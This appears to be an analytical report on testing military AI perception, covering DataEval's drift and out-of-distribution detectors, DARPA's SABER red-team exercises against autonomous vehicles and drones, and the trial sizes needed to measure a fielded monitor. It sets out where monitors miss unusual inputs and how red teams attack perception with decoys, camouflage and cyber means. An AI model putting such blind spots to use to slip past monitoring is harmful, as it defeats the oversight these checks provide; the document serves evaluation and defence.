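The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), develops software for testing AI models. Kitware, a JATIC contractor, says on its page *CDAO JATIC* that the programme was needed because different defence programmes were building their own test tools, with little assurance that these would work together. In its 2022 slides, *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, CDAO still listed as an open question how to equip fielded systems for continuous monitoring.

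JATIC's DataEval library provides two kinds of check for new images. Drift detection tests whether a batch as a whole differs from the training data, while OOD detection scores each image individually. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* documentation recommends using both, because a batch can pass the drift test while containing a few very unusual images.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, DataEval's suggested starting point for drift, shows why. It compares the distribution of one feature in the two sets and measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves:

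$$\text{KS} = \sup_x \lvert F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\rvert$$

With 10,000 reference chips and a batch of 1,000, the gap must exceed about 4.5 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. If 1% of the batch shows an unlisted vehicle and nothing else has changed, those ten chips can move the curve by at most 1 point, so the test will usually miss them even if they look nothing like the training data.

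Very large batches have the opposite problem. With a million chips in each set, a gap of 0.2 points is statistically significant, though it may have no effect on accuracy. One of DataEval's other drift tests, which uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, avoids this by treating every batch as if it had at most 75 images. It then raises an alarm only if the average error rises by about 0.2 standard deviations. But if 1% of the images have errors five standard deviations above normal, the average rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, so the test would miss them however large the batch.

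DataEval can also look for drift in the classifier's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its predictions. This method ignores image changes that don't affect the predictions, such as harmless changes in lighting. The documentation warns that the method also misses shifts that cause confident misclassifications, and that finding those requires correct labels from the field.

Whether an entropy-based drift test would have detected a change between the two tests of Simpson's program depends on how confident the program was in the first. Suppose it chose between two classes. If its confidence fell from 99.9% on every image to 90%, the entropy rose from 0.008 to 0.325 nats, which a drift test could easily detect. If its confidence was 90% in both tests, the entropy didn't change and the drift test would have found nothing.

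### DataEval's results on handwritten digits

DataEval's tutorial *Identify out-of-distribution samples* compares six of the library's OOD detectors. It trains them on images of the digits 0 to 7 and tests them on 1,000 new images of those digits and 1,000 images of 8s and 9s. It sets each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the training images.

| Detector | Known digits accepted | Unseen digits flagged |
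|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, by angle | 95.2% | 37.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, by distance | 95.8% | 21.8% |
| Autoencoder | 92.7% | 27.4% |
| Variational autoencoder | 93.9% | 4.8% |
| Autoencoder with Gaussian mixture | 94.3% | 16.3% |
| Variational autoencoder with Gaussian mixture | 94.7% | 14.9% |

The variational autoencoder flagged 6.1% of known digits but 4.8% of unseen ones, so it did worse than flagging digits at random. The autoencoder with a Gaussian mixture gave unseen digits an average score of 0.70, compared with 0.015 for known ones, but flagged only 16% of the unseen digits. A few extreme scores probably raised the average, which makes it a poor guide to how many unseen digits a threshold will catch.

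The tutorial stresses that its networks have generic designs and are trained for only three passes through the data, so better training could change the ranking. Its results on digits do not measure detection rates on tanks, but they show that a detector from an official test library can miss most unknowns that resemble the known classes, even when its threshold works as intended on familiar data.

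Some of the library's checks are better suited to testing than to use in a missile seeker. For example, one OOD detector repeatedly trains new classifiers on each batch to tell the reference images from the incoming ones, and flags images that are consistently recognised as new. That takes too much computation for a decision on a single image chip in flight. According to DataEval, the library doesn't cover adversarial or natural robustness. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists a separate toolkit, NRTK, which alters images to imitate realistic operating conditions.

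DataEval's software and documentation are public, but the results of military tests belong to whoever supplies the model and the images, so they aren't necessarily public. The CDAO lists JATIC as a resource on its testing page, but the page is undated, so the listing doesn't show whether the programme is still active in 2026.

### DARPA's SABER programme

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) tests how well AI-enabled military systems withstand deliberate attacks. According to DARPA's *SABER*, there is less research on these attacks than on natural changes in data, and researchers usually test them under much more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, so the risks to deployed systems remain largely unknown.

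The programme is building a red team to play the opponent. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle by interfering with its perception. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. The attacks can combine physical changes, such as camouflage and decoys, with cyber attacks and electronic warfare.

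Each exercise has four experiments, which score the red team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}, \qquad P = \frac{N}{B}$$

B is the system's performance without an attack, and N is its performance under attack. T and C are the attack's time and cost on a normalised scale, and the weights θ add up to one. The third experiment has to raise R by 20% over the first, and the goal for the fourth is 40%.

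Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 12 km/h under attack, so P is 0.6. With equal weights and T and C both at 0.5, R is about 1.9. Cutting T and C to 0.27 raises R by 40%, even if the vehicle is no slower. R can therefore rise because attacks take fewer resources, even if they do no more damage.

The definition for drones also seems to contain a mistake. The slides define N as the mission failure rate, but then a more successful attack would raise P and lower R. The formula works as intended if N is the success rate under attack.

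To measure the monitor itself, the team would have to record which inputs it flagged and whether each alarm was correct, because speed and mission success don't measure it directly. If a monitor stops the vehicle whenever the scene looks unfamiliar, its false alarms lower the average speed and count as a success for the red team. If it misses a decoy that doesn't affect the route, the speed may not change.

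SABER is at an early stage. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reproduces the notice of an award to BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) values the award at $3.9 million. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

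DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme, and SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that the first four months are for preparation. If the 24 months began with the February award, the ground vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise until November 2027. No exercise results seem to have been published yet, and some may never be, because Bastian's plan separates parts of the work with classification barriers.

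### What a rate for a fielded monitor would require

None of these sources gives a hit rate or false-alarm rate for a runtime monitor in a fielded weapon or a military trial, though armed forces may hold such rates in restricted reports. Copley and colleagues' British study was intended to lead to operational use, but it measured missed objects and false detections on image collections.

A single account such as Simpson's can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Counting such stories would not give a failure rate either, because officials and journalists are more likely to repeat a striking failure than an ordinary success. A programme description is evidence of what an organisation plans to test and which risks it takes seriously, but not of whether the resulting system works.

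Measuring the two rates takes many encounters. To estimate a hit rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, a trial needs about 100 independent encounters with unlisted vehicles. If these make up 1% of the objects in view, the trial needs about 10,000 encounters in total. Testers can save time by placing unlisted vehicles on the range, but then they choose the unknowns themselves, as laboratory researchers do. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would require the monitor to process 299 independent familiar targets without an alarm.

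Someone also has to establish what each object was. This is easy on a test range, because the testers know which vehicles they parked there. In combat, nobody may ever inspect a target that the system declined to attack, so the record may not show whether the alarm was correct.
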